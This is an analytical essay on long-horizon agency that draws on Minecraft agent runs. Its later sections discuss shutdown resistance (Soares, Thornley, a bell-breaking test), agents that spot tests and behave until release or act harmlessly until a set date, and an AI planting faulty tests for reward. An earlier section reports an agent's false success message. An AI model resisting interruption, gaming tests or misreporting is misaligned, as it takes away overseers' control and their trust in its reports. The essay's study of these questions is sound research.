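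The agents talked through the game's chat and kept notes, some private and some shared. Each agent condensed its context when the context grew too long, so it had to write down anything it would need later. The agents had web search but apparently didn't use it for the game. None of their programs made a network request or referred to a web source, and the agents never mentioned one in chat. This evidence is indirect, since an agent could have searched without leaving a trace in its programs or chat.

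The researchers set the game to Easy, which makes monsters less dangerous. The players still died 605 times before one of them killed the dragon, 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program.

This arrangement removes much of what made getting a diamond hard for VPT and Dreamer 4. Mineflayer lets an agent look up which blocks lie behind solid rock, so it doesn't have to guess where to dig. The team had iron tools after 14 minutes and diamonds within two hours. However, the agents knew the order of steps from what Gemini had learned about Minecraft in training, rather than from a list of prompts like Dreamer 4's.

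### From 16 million to 13

The run lasted 98,040 seconds, or about 1.96 million ticks for each player. That is roughly 81 times the figure for a diamond.

| Unit | Whole team | Average per player |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model wrote | 16 million | 4 million |
| Ticks | 7.8 million | 1.96 million |
| Calls to the model | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Programs | 2,783 | 696 |
| Steps in the researchers' list | 13 | Shared |

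The tick count includes about 20 minutes when the server was restarting and nothing in the world moved. Those minutes add about 24,000 ticks per player, as many as people usually quote for an entire diamond run.

Ticks are an especially poor measure of choices here. Each player was running a program only about 40% of the time, and its agent spent the rest reading results, thinking or writing. Even while a program ran, Mineflayer and its plugin handled the individual movements. VPT's network outputs an action every twentieth of a second, whereas a Gemini agent called its model about once every 16 seconds.

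The team made about as many model calls as there are actions in a 20-minute diamond run, but this is a coincidence, and the two units are very different. A call produced nearly 700 tokens on average, some of them reasoning, while a VPT action might only hold the attack key for another tick.

Programs are closer to what a person would call an action. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, or 670 ticks, during which the agent usually had to rely on instructions it had already written. This sometimes caused errors. One program written by the agent auratian posted a false success message in the chat because it didn't check the result first. Auratian corrected the claim two minutes later.

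### Which steps depended on earlier ones

In the abstract, the researchers say that winning required a coherent plan across "thousands of dependent steps". A figure in the paper shows thirteen dependent steps and when the team first reached each one. The table adds what each step required on the route the team seems to have taken.

| Step | Time reached (hours:minutes) | Directly requires |
|---|---|---|
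| Stone tools | 0:06 | Nothing on this list |
| Iron tools | 0:14 | Stone tools |
| Bucket | 0:14 | Stone tools |
| Flint and steel | 1:04 | Stone tools |
| Nether portal | 1:42 | Bucket, flint and steel |
| Nether fortress | 2:57 | Nether portal |
| Ender pearls | 3:06 | Nether portal |
| Blaze rods | 4:17 | Nether fortress |
| Eyes of Ender | 10:43 | Ender pearls, blaze rods |
| Stronghold | 13:17 | Eyes of Ender |
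| The End | 13:33 | Stronghold |
| Ten healing crystals destroyed | 26:34 | The End |
| Dragon killed | 27:14 | The End and, in practice, the crystals |

The list doesn't include a diamond, because a player can make the portal's obsidian by pouring water over lava.

The longest chain in this table has ten steps. Adding the items that come before the bucket on the diamond ladder, from the log to the iron ingot, brings it to 17, compared with ten for the diamond. The dragon run took 81 times as many ticks as a typical diamond run, but its longest chain of requirements was less than twice as long. The total depends on which subgoals are listed. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, for example, divides the dragon task into 24 milestones.

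The "thousands" presumably refers to the 2,783 programs. They can't form a single chain, because four players were running them side by side. Whether a given program depended on earlier ones also has several possible answers:

- **Reused code.** The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs. One of these, a counter that stops leftover code from an earlier program, appears in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total. But this shows only that the agents reused a tool. An agent could have written the same few lines again and done equally well.
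- **The state of the world.** Nearly every program starts from the position and inventory that earlier ones left behind. That would also be true of a player who wandered around aimlessly for a day.
- **Earlier results.** Some programs needed a particular fact or item from an earlier one, such as the coordinates of a chest or the pearls inside it. This is the kind of dependence that a plan has to take into account.

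About 22% of the programs ended in an error, and many others must have gone towards replacing what players lost when they died. These programs followed earlier ones without necessarily bringing the team closer to the dragon.

The researchers recorded every program with its output, so someone could trace back from the dragon's death and count the programs that contributed to it, but the paper doesn't include that count. The true number of dependent steps could be well above 17, because "destroy ten crystals" alone involved ten climbs under attack, but the published figures don't show that it runs into the thousands.

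### Between seven minutes and 45 hours

The researchers give two human times for comparison. The median time to finish Minecraft's main story is 45 hours on HowLongToBeat, a website where players report how long games took them. The speedrun record in a random world is under seven minutes, a difference of nearly 400 times.

Neither figure measures how long a competent person needs. Minecraft players don't have to hurry to the dragon, so the 45 hours probably include a lot of building and exploring. A record is the best of a very large number of attempts by people who have practised every step, and the winner was usually lucky with the landscape too. METR's method, which averages the times of skilled people who are new to a task, would presumably give a time in between.

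The action count also looks odd next to the record. Seven minutes is 8,400 ticks, so someone has finished the whole game in about a third of the 24,000 actions that researchers quote for getting a single diamond.

Whether the team was faster than an ordinary player depends on which hours we count. The run took 27 hours, compared with the 45-hour median, but four players were working at once. Together they spent about 109 player-hours in the game, more than twice the median. They had programs running for about 44 of those player-hours, which is close to the median.

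### Choices that paid off later

The team made several choices that had little immediate use. Ten minutes into the run, another agent, janesick, proposed dividing the work, and the team soon settled into roles. One player scouted for flint, food and beds, one went underground for diamonds, one smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal, which the team lit about an hour and a half later.

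They also collected ender pearls long before they could use them. Endermen, the monsters that drop pearls, are nearly three blocks tall and teleport towards any player who looks at them. Three of the agents built shelters two blocks high, from which they could attack without letting the Endermen in. The team had 15 pearls in a shared chest after five and a half hours and made its first Eyes of Ender more than five hours after that. This delay makes their foresight look greater than it was, because pearls are on any list of what the task requires and the delay came from trouble with the other ingredient.

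The search for the stronghold is better evidence. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, which gives the direction but not the distance. janesick threw two eyes from different places, recorded each one's position every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines crossed. The first throw was from the point (17.5, −164.5), in the direction (0.324, −0.946), and the crossing point lay about 1,280 blocks along that line:

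(17.5, −164.5) + 1,280 × (0.324, −0.946) ≈ (432, −1376).

The portal room was 43 metres from there. Finding a location takes both throws, so janesick had to plan at least two actions together. However, Minecraft players have used this trick for years, so Gemini could have taken it from its training data instead of working it out.

The team then had to carry the eyes 1.3 kilometres to the portal. On the way, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve. Items that a dead player drops vanish after a few minutes, so auratian and janesick each sent their teammate bulicame the exact location and the deadline. bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare.

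The clearest case of accepting a loss for a later gain came after 17 and a half hours, when the dragon was stuck. The agents had worked out that it would reset if nobody was in the End, so all four jumped into the void within six minutes, which killed them and returned them to their beds. A player who always pursued the nearest reward would never do this, though that strategy nearly always works on the diamond ladder.

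These agents also wrote down much of what they intended to do, so researchers can read their plans instead of searching for them inside a network. Writing a plan down doesn't prove that it guided the agent's play. To test whether it did, researchers could change an agent's notes partway through an attempt and see whether its behaviour changes to match, much as Bush and colleagues edited routes inside the Sokoban network.

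### Seven hours without a plan for the crystals

In the End, ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon. The team arrived there after 13 and a half hours, but auratian didn't point out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon to full health until about 21 hours into the run. It also worked out that the players could reach them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside each pillar, climbing up and punching the crystal. They destroyed all ten over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

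Any guide to the fight explains what the crystals do, and the researchers say that Gemini knows a great deal about Minecraft, so the agents probably already had this information but didn't use it when they prepared. A person planning ahead would normally have brought a bow to shoot the crystals. The dragon killed players 69 times during the fight, and the delay before anyone dealt with the crystals took up more than a quarter of the run.

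Dying had little consequence, and a team that can fail dozens of times and try again has less reason to work everything out beforehand. The agents did learn from their failures, and between attempts they wrote rules for each other, such as never to wait on the platform where players arrive.

Some lessons don't seem to have carried over to similar situations. In the Nether, janesick burned to death while carrying twelve blaze powder, the other ingredient of the eyes, and the team needed more than six hours to get enough powder back. Later, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve finished eyes. Splitting the items among the team would have limited the loss in either case.

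Each player died about once every 11 minutes. Under DreamerV3's rules, most of these agents' attempts would probably have ended with a death long before reaching the End. The run shows that the agents could persist and recover, which the formula pᴺ does not account for.

### GPT-6 Astra's 141 hours

A month earlier, the evaluation company Vals AI had let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra put its most valuable items in a chest. A creeper, an exploding monster, then destroyed both the chest and the bed where Astra would reappear after dying. Astra discovered the loss some time later and spent several hours growing potatoes.

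According to IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra had built a partly automatic farm for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls. Six rods make enough powder for twelve eyes, but each eye also needs a pearl, so Astra was probably still nine pearls short. The report adds that after the explosion, Astra reminded itself to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for a creeper, which suggests that it was playing from the picture on the screen, since a Mineflayer program would have received the plant's name as text.

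If the game ran throughout, Astra's 141 hours come to about 10 million ticks, five times as many as each Gemini player had. Yet Astra completed only about eight of the thirteen steps. By ticks alone, its unfinished attempt was by far the longer achievement, and each hour it spent growing potatoes added 72,000 ticks.

Storing valuables in a chest is a form of planning, because it keeps them safe if the player dies. The Gemini team stored its pearls this way. Astra's mistake was leaving everything in one unprotected place next to its only bed.

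The loss was recoverable, since the world still existed and Astra knew how to get the same items again. Growing food is a sensible first step after losing everything, but hours of it suggest that Astra was no longer working towards the dragon. Tom's Hardware calls the model "apparently sad", and IT之家 compares its caution to the after-effects of trauma. A more mundane explanation is that Astra kept rereading its own warnings, which kept it close to home. The published reports don't contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

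### Without a second run

The Gemini run was the first one the researchers launched, so they didn't select it from a series of failures. Still, a set-up with a 10% success rate could succeed on its first attempt. Astra's result is just as uncertain, because without the creeper it might have finished, or lost everything in some other way a day later.

Nobody repeated the Gemini run with a single player, without the shared notes or without the route-finding plugin, so we can't tell how much the team, the notes or the plugin contributed. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* cites two hobby projects that offer some hints. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty on 15 September, using 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. In the other, a planner and a separate model for choosing actions killed it on Peaceful, the easiest setting, in a fixed world known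 to suit speedruns. So a team isn't essential, at least when people supply more of the tools or choose the world.

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* compares memory systems more carefully. GPT-6 Astra reached 16 of the 24 dragon milestones with a searchable store of its past observations, notes and plans, and averaged 12.7 with the best of the other memory systems. Better records of past play evidently help with a task this long, although neither version killed the dragon.

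The effect of prior knowledge is harder to isolate, because the internet is full of instructions for beating Minecraft. Corrêa and colleagues' test with random names could be adapted to Minecraft by changing the recipes, or what the crystals do, so that an agent would have to discover the rules before it could use them to plan.

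## Which measure bears on claims about long-horizon agency

Minecraft results can seem to support at least four claims about AI agents:

- Endurance: an agent can keep acting competently for a long time.
- Foresight: it chooses its present actions for the sake of distant outcomes.
- General goal pursuit: training on long tasks tends to produce agents that pursue goals in other settings too.
- Resistance: such agents would gather resources or resist interruption, because both help with almost any goal.

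Acting over a long period and planning far ahead can occur separately. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees for years without any lookahead, while a person who starts a pension at 25 plans decades ahead in an afternoon. A claim that an agent does either therefore needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Relevant evidence | Evidence that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance | Reliability over longer and longer runs, and recovery from setbacks | Action counts, subgoal counts, planning depth |
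| Foresight | Success where the planning depth is high, and early choices that change when a later outcome changes | Action counts, subgoal counts, human time, context length |
| General goal pursuit | The delay between actions and rewards in training, and behaviour on unfamiliar tasks | The length of training episodes |
| Resistance | Choices about resources and shutdown | Any measure of length |

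A tick count measures how long an attempt lasts, but endurance depends on how often attempts of that length succeed. Measuring endurance may not require long tests. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes short tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compares the scores with results on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems. A simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results suggest that short tests can measure much of what a more complex task demands.

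The most relevant measure for claims about foresight is the planning horizon, which the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines in *Agent Design Space* as how far ahead an agent looks when it decides what to do. In the textbook's example, a dog called by its owner runs for a reward a few seconds away but presumably does nothing for a reward months away, whereas a person may work hard now to have a holiday next year. Context length doesn't measure foresight, because it is how far back an agent can see. The discount horizon is slightly relevant because it limits how much foresight training can reward.

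Whether training produces general goal pursuit depends on what it rewarded and how long after the action the reward came. DreamerV3's episodes were long, but because of discounting it learned mostly from the rewards for the next item or two. For the purposes of this claim, it trained on a series of short tasks. Its success on those tasks also can't show whether it would pursue other goals elsewhere.

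An agent can only show resistance when it has a relevant choice. VPT had a small choice about resources. The items on the reward list take five logs to craft, but Baker and colleagues rewarded up to eight because spare wood can serve as fuel or make another table. The agent rarely collected the extra logs. This is weak evidence, but it gives no sign of a general tendency to stockpile.

### What counts as a long horizon

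Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the first two claims are closely connected. He thinks AI's weakness at long tasks and its lack of apparent desires are more or less the same fact. In his sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

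Soares reasons that the world is so large that any plan for a distant target will run into unforeseen obstacles. An agent that switches targets after each obstacle will rarely reach the original one, so an agent that succeeds must keep returning to its target, which is what "wanting" means here. Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one its developers trained it on. People evolved desires that used to spread their genes, and then invented birth control. An AI of this kind would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

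Soares gives no length in hours or steps. His examples are novel large-scale engineering projects and long book series with lots of foreshadowing, and he treats the distinction as a matter of degree. A diamond run fits his definition a little, because each world is new and monsters and lava get in the way. But the definition also requires the agent to head for diamonds from unusual starting points, and VPT doesn't always do this. It once chose a tree over diamond ore while holding an iron pickaxe. The Gemini team fits the definition much better, since it returned to the same goal after 605 deaths.

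However, the definition leaves out where the target comes from. The Gemini agents pursued the dragon because a short instruction named it, and a different instruction would presumably have given them a different goal. The danger Soares describes requires a target that stays the same when people try to change it, and the agents' persistence against monsters is no evidence that theirs would.

A reviewer commenting below the essay accepts the link between doing long tasks and wanting things, but gives three ways this might not lead to disaster. The AI might also want to act with integrity, and that desire could prevail when it conflicts with the other. Its desires might be built so that betraying people in new situations never looks attractive. Or developers could keep people in the loop and avoid building AIs that pursue distant goals on their own.

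*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) uses a much stricter definition. It calls a goal long-term only if it requires planning on a scale comparable to taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of agents involved. It classes winning at chess, designing a bridge and picking stocks for next week as short-term goals, and maximising a company's value over the next decade as a long-term one. Obtaining a diamond and killing the Ender Dragon are both short-term by this standard.

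Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build an AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would have a decisive advantage over people who use AIs with short-term goals. They argue mainly that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one looks, because real events become unpredictable. Elaborate weather models, for example, are most useful for forecasts of days to weeks. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, where future heads of large companies scored lower than future doctors (about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2). Minecraft can't settle this question, but the search for diamonds illustrates their point on a small scale, since foresight helps little in finding hidden ore.

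Barak and Edelman also imagine an AI that is rewarded whenever software it writes passes its tests, and that writes the tests for its own future work. It could plant a faulty test, losing some reward now to earn more later, but they argue that training never favours this trade if it scores each task separately. Dreamer 4 was trained similarly, with a separate reward for each task, so by this reasoning its log-collecting is not evidence that it has the goal of getting diamonds. Barak and Edelman concede that training on short episodes might produce long-term goals by accident. A reader commenting below the essay questions their categories, pointing out that scientific programmes can take decades and that good software engineers plan ahead.

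Michael Cohen and colleagues define the horizon by how an agent chooses. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) singles out "long-term planning agents" for regulation. A 2024 Center for AI Policy podcast interview with Cohen defines these as algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition doesn't specify a number of steps or hours.

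Cohen's central example is reinforcement learning with distant rewards. He argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would be very good at maximising reward, and that fully maximising it means removing anything that might interrupt the reward, including people. Developers can't reliably test for this, because a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until its release. He would therefore ban such agents above a certain level of capability until researchers know how to make them safe. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people.

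Whether a diamond agent meets the definition depends on how it learned. The version of VPT that only copied human players would be exempt. DreamerV3 maximises reward, but the definition leaves unclear whether a 17-second discount horizon is long, and the agent is far less capable than the systems that worry Cohen. Gemini is harder to classify. Cohen said in 2024 that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. By the time of his talk *The loss of control of AI* (2026), he thought AI companies might be heading towards the dangerous kind.

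One of Cohen's proposed solutions shows why action counts are the wrong measure of long-horizon agency. He describes an agent that works in a sealed room and cares only about its reward in the current episode. The door opens only after the episode ends, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the world outside. Cohen calls this agent myopic, even though its episode could last 24,000 actions or a million. In his talk, he warns that myopia and the other known solutions all seem to make systems less capable.

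At the other extreme from Barak and Edelman, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) counts any task that needs an ongoing process or extended thinking as long-horizon, with tic-tac-toe among its simplest examples. People who disagree about whether AI can handle long horizons may therefore mean tasks that differ in length by a factor of millions.

### From 24,000 actions to foresight

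The inference from a long run to foresight has three premises:

1. The agent took about 24,000 low-level actions and ended up with a diamond.
2. It couldn't have obtained the diamond without its early actions, such as chopping down a tree.
3. An agent that regularly takes the early actions a distant outcome requires takes them for the sake of that outcome.

The first two are roughly true of a successful run. The third is false if a nearer goal explains the early actions just as well, as it does when rewards or prompts supply the subgoals. If Hafner and colleagues deleted the diamond's reward from DreamerV3's list, the value of the agent's first choices would change by less than a billionth of a point, even on generous assumptions. Dreamer 4's prompt to mine logs would work equally well in a world without diamonds.

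*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a system that divides the diamond task among several agents, one trained for each intermediate item, an approach that had done well in the MineRL competitions. Even if such a sequence of agents took a million actions, the agent that collects logs would need no goal beyond collecting them.

Sometimes another model supplies the agent's foresight. In *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a language model wrote the reward function for a Minecraft agent that couldn't explore effectively for diamonds when rewards were sparse. The language model also analyzed failed attempts. When it found that the agent had died in lava, for instance, it proposed a penalty, so the agent only had to learn to avoid the penalty rather than foresee the danger. Feedback from these analyses raised the success rate on a diamond exploration task from 40.5%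 to 45.2%.

Hafner and colleagues rewarded DreamerV3 for each item only once per episode, although it needs several of some items to make the next. One log makes just enough planks for a crafting table, so the agent has to gather more wood without an immediate reward before it can make a pickaxe. DreamerV3 learned this from scratch, which suggests that it can act for a reward a minute or so away. A 24,000-action run contains many such stretches, but that doesn't mean the agent looks 20 minutes ahead. VPT needed less foresight here, because it earned a reward for each log.

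### From a dozen subgoals to no foresight

Completing the diamond task also doesn't show that an agent lacks long-range goals. The recipe has a planning depth of one because a player can take its dozen subgoals one at a time. That depth measures what the task requires rather than what the agent can do, and far-sighted and short-sighted agents can both complete the task.

The number of subgoals also doesn't measure how far apart they are. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which builds on Cohen and colleagues' proposal, warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a set date, when people would already be using it in the real world. That plan has only two steps, waiting and then acting, but it could span years and would be much more worrying than a twelve-step plan for getting a diamond.

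It also matters who writes the list of steps. Researchers wrote Dreamer 4's list, while the Gemini agents supplied their own order of steps. A short list may be the result of planning, in which case its length is a poor measure of how much planning it took.

A list also leaves out how an agent responds when the plan goes wrong. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* distinguishes static planning, which produces a plan, from dynamic planning, which adapts it to new information. The paper speculates that dynamic planning is important for long tasks. In its basic version, dynamic planning means making a new plan whenever something changes. On the diamond ladder, a simple program like the one that directed Mirror can do this. The Gemini team faced harder cases, such as the stuck dragon.

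### Testing a choice that pays off late

A good test of foresight needs an early choice that has an immediate drawback and a much later benefit, with no reward or prompt encouraging it in the meantime. The crafting table that Baker and colleagues discuss is a natural example, but its benefit comes too soon to test a 20-minute horizon.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examines a similar problem in language-model agents. Agents that choose each step by how good it looks at the time make early commitments that they can't reverse and that later lead to failure. The paper also proves that looking ahead by a single step can avoid traps that defeat every strategy that chooses steps this way. Some Minecraft experiments cover other parts of the test. Hafner and colleagues' cloned agents played without prompts, and *Auto MC-Reward* includes a run with sparse rewards. Neither experiment was built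 around an early choice that causes harm later.

Researchers could combine these elements by adding a lamp to the game. The lamp is near the starting point, takes one minute to fetch and disappears if the player leaves it there. It is useless until the player has an iron pickaxe, when it makes diamond ore visible through rock. Suppose making the pickaxe takes 12 minutes and finding diamond then takes eight minutes without the lamp or two with it. An agent that fetches the lamp first gets its diamond after 15 minutes instead of 20.

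Whether the lamp is worth taking depends on the rewards and the discount factor. The table shows the total reward, discounted to the start of the game, if everything goes on schedule. Each rewarded item earns one point, and the first eleven items are evenly spaced over the 12 minutes.

| Rewarded items | γ | Value of skipping the lamp | Value of taking the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.0005 |
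| All twelve | 0.99996 | 8.53 | 8.25 |
| Diamond only | 0.997 | 5 × 10⁻³² | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Diamond only | 0.99996 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

In the second row, an agent that earns milestone rewards should skip the lamp even with a discount horizon of almost 21 minutes, because fetching it delays eleven points by a minute to bring one point forward by five minutes. A perfectly far-sighted agent would therefore look short-sighted in this test. In the third row, taking the lamp is better, but the values are far too small to learn from, so only the last combination gives a fair test.

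Rewarding only the diamond makes the first reward very hard to find. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) calls it practically impossible to obtain a diamond by random exploration. Researchers could start some training episodes near the end of the task, much as Ryu and colleagues started some of theirs partway through. Giving the agent the lamp in half of these episodes would let it learn what the lamp does. Any human recordings they use should not show players fetching the lamp.

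Small faults in the game would also matter more with a single reward. While building DreamerV3's test environment, Hafner and colleagues found that the original competition software ended an episode as soon as the diamond ore broke, often before the player had picked up the diamond, so many successful attempts went unrewarded. An agent with twelve rewards loses one of them to this fault, but an agent with only one can lose most of its training signal.

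A trained agent that takes the lamp could still be acting out of habit. To check, the researchers would train it further on short episodes that start underground, with an iron pickaxe and a lamp that no longer works. They would then stop training, return the agent to the start of the full game and see whether it still fetches the lamp. For comparison, a second copy of the agent would get the same extra training with a working lamp.

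| Before the extra training | After training with a broken lamp | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the lamp | Not tested | The agent doesn't look that far ahead, or it never learned what the lamp does |
| Takes the lamp | Still takes it | Habit: the distant reward shaped the choice during training, but the agent doesn't consider it when choosing |
| Takes the lamp | Skips it, while the comparison copy still takes it | The agent takes the lamp because of what it expects the lamp to do later |

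The researchers could tell a language-model agent that the lamp is broken, and most current models would probably leave it. Fetching a working lamp without a reminder might be harder, as the Gemini team's delay in dealing with the dragon's crystals suggests.

### Adding an interruption

The Gemini run didn't test whether the agents would resist interruption. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, researchers could pause or stop the agents at any time but had no cause to intervene. After the dragon died, the players ran only 56 more programs in the remaining day or so of the session. This is consistent with a goal that ended when the dragon died, but it doesn't show how the agents would have reacted to being stopped halfway through.

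An agent may resist shutdown even without a distant goal. Thornley (2025) discusses two theorems which imply that, under certain innocuous-seeming conditions, agents will rarely be indifferent about when they shut down. If an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, it will prefer the long run once that run becomes even slightly better, and one more log could be enough of an improvement.

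To test this in Minecraft, researchers could add a bell that ends the episode 30 seconds after it rings, unless the agent spends five seconds breaking it. For an agent with DreamerV3's discount factor and an item one minute away, breaking the bell is worth about 0.02 points and leaving it alone is worth nothing, so even this short-sighted agent has a reason to resist interruption. If it could disable the bell only at the start of the game, ten minutes before the bell rang, the five-second delay to its first rewards would lower its discounted return by more than disabling the bell would raise it. A far-sighted agent could still gain from acting that early, so the discount horizon would mainly affect how far ahead an agent starts to prevent an interruption.
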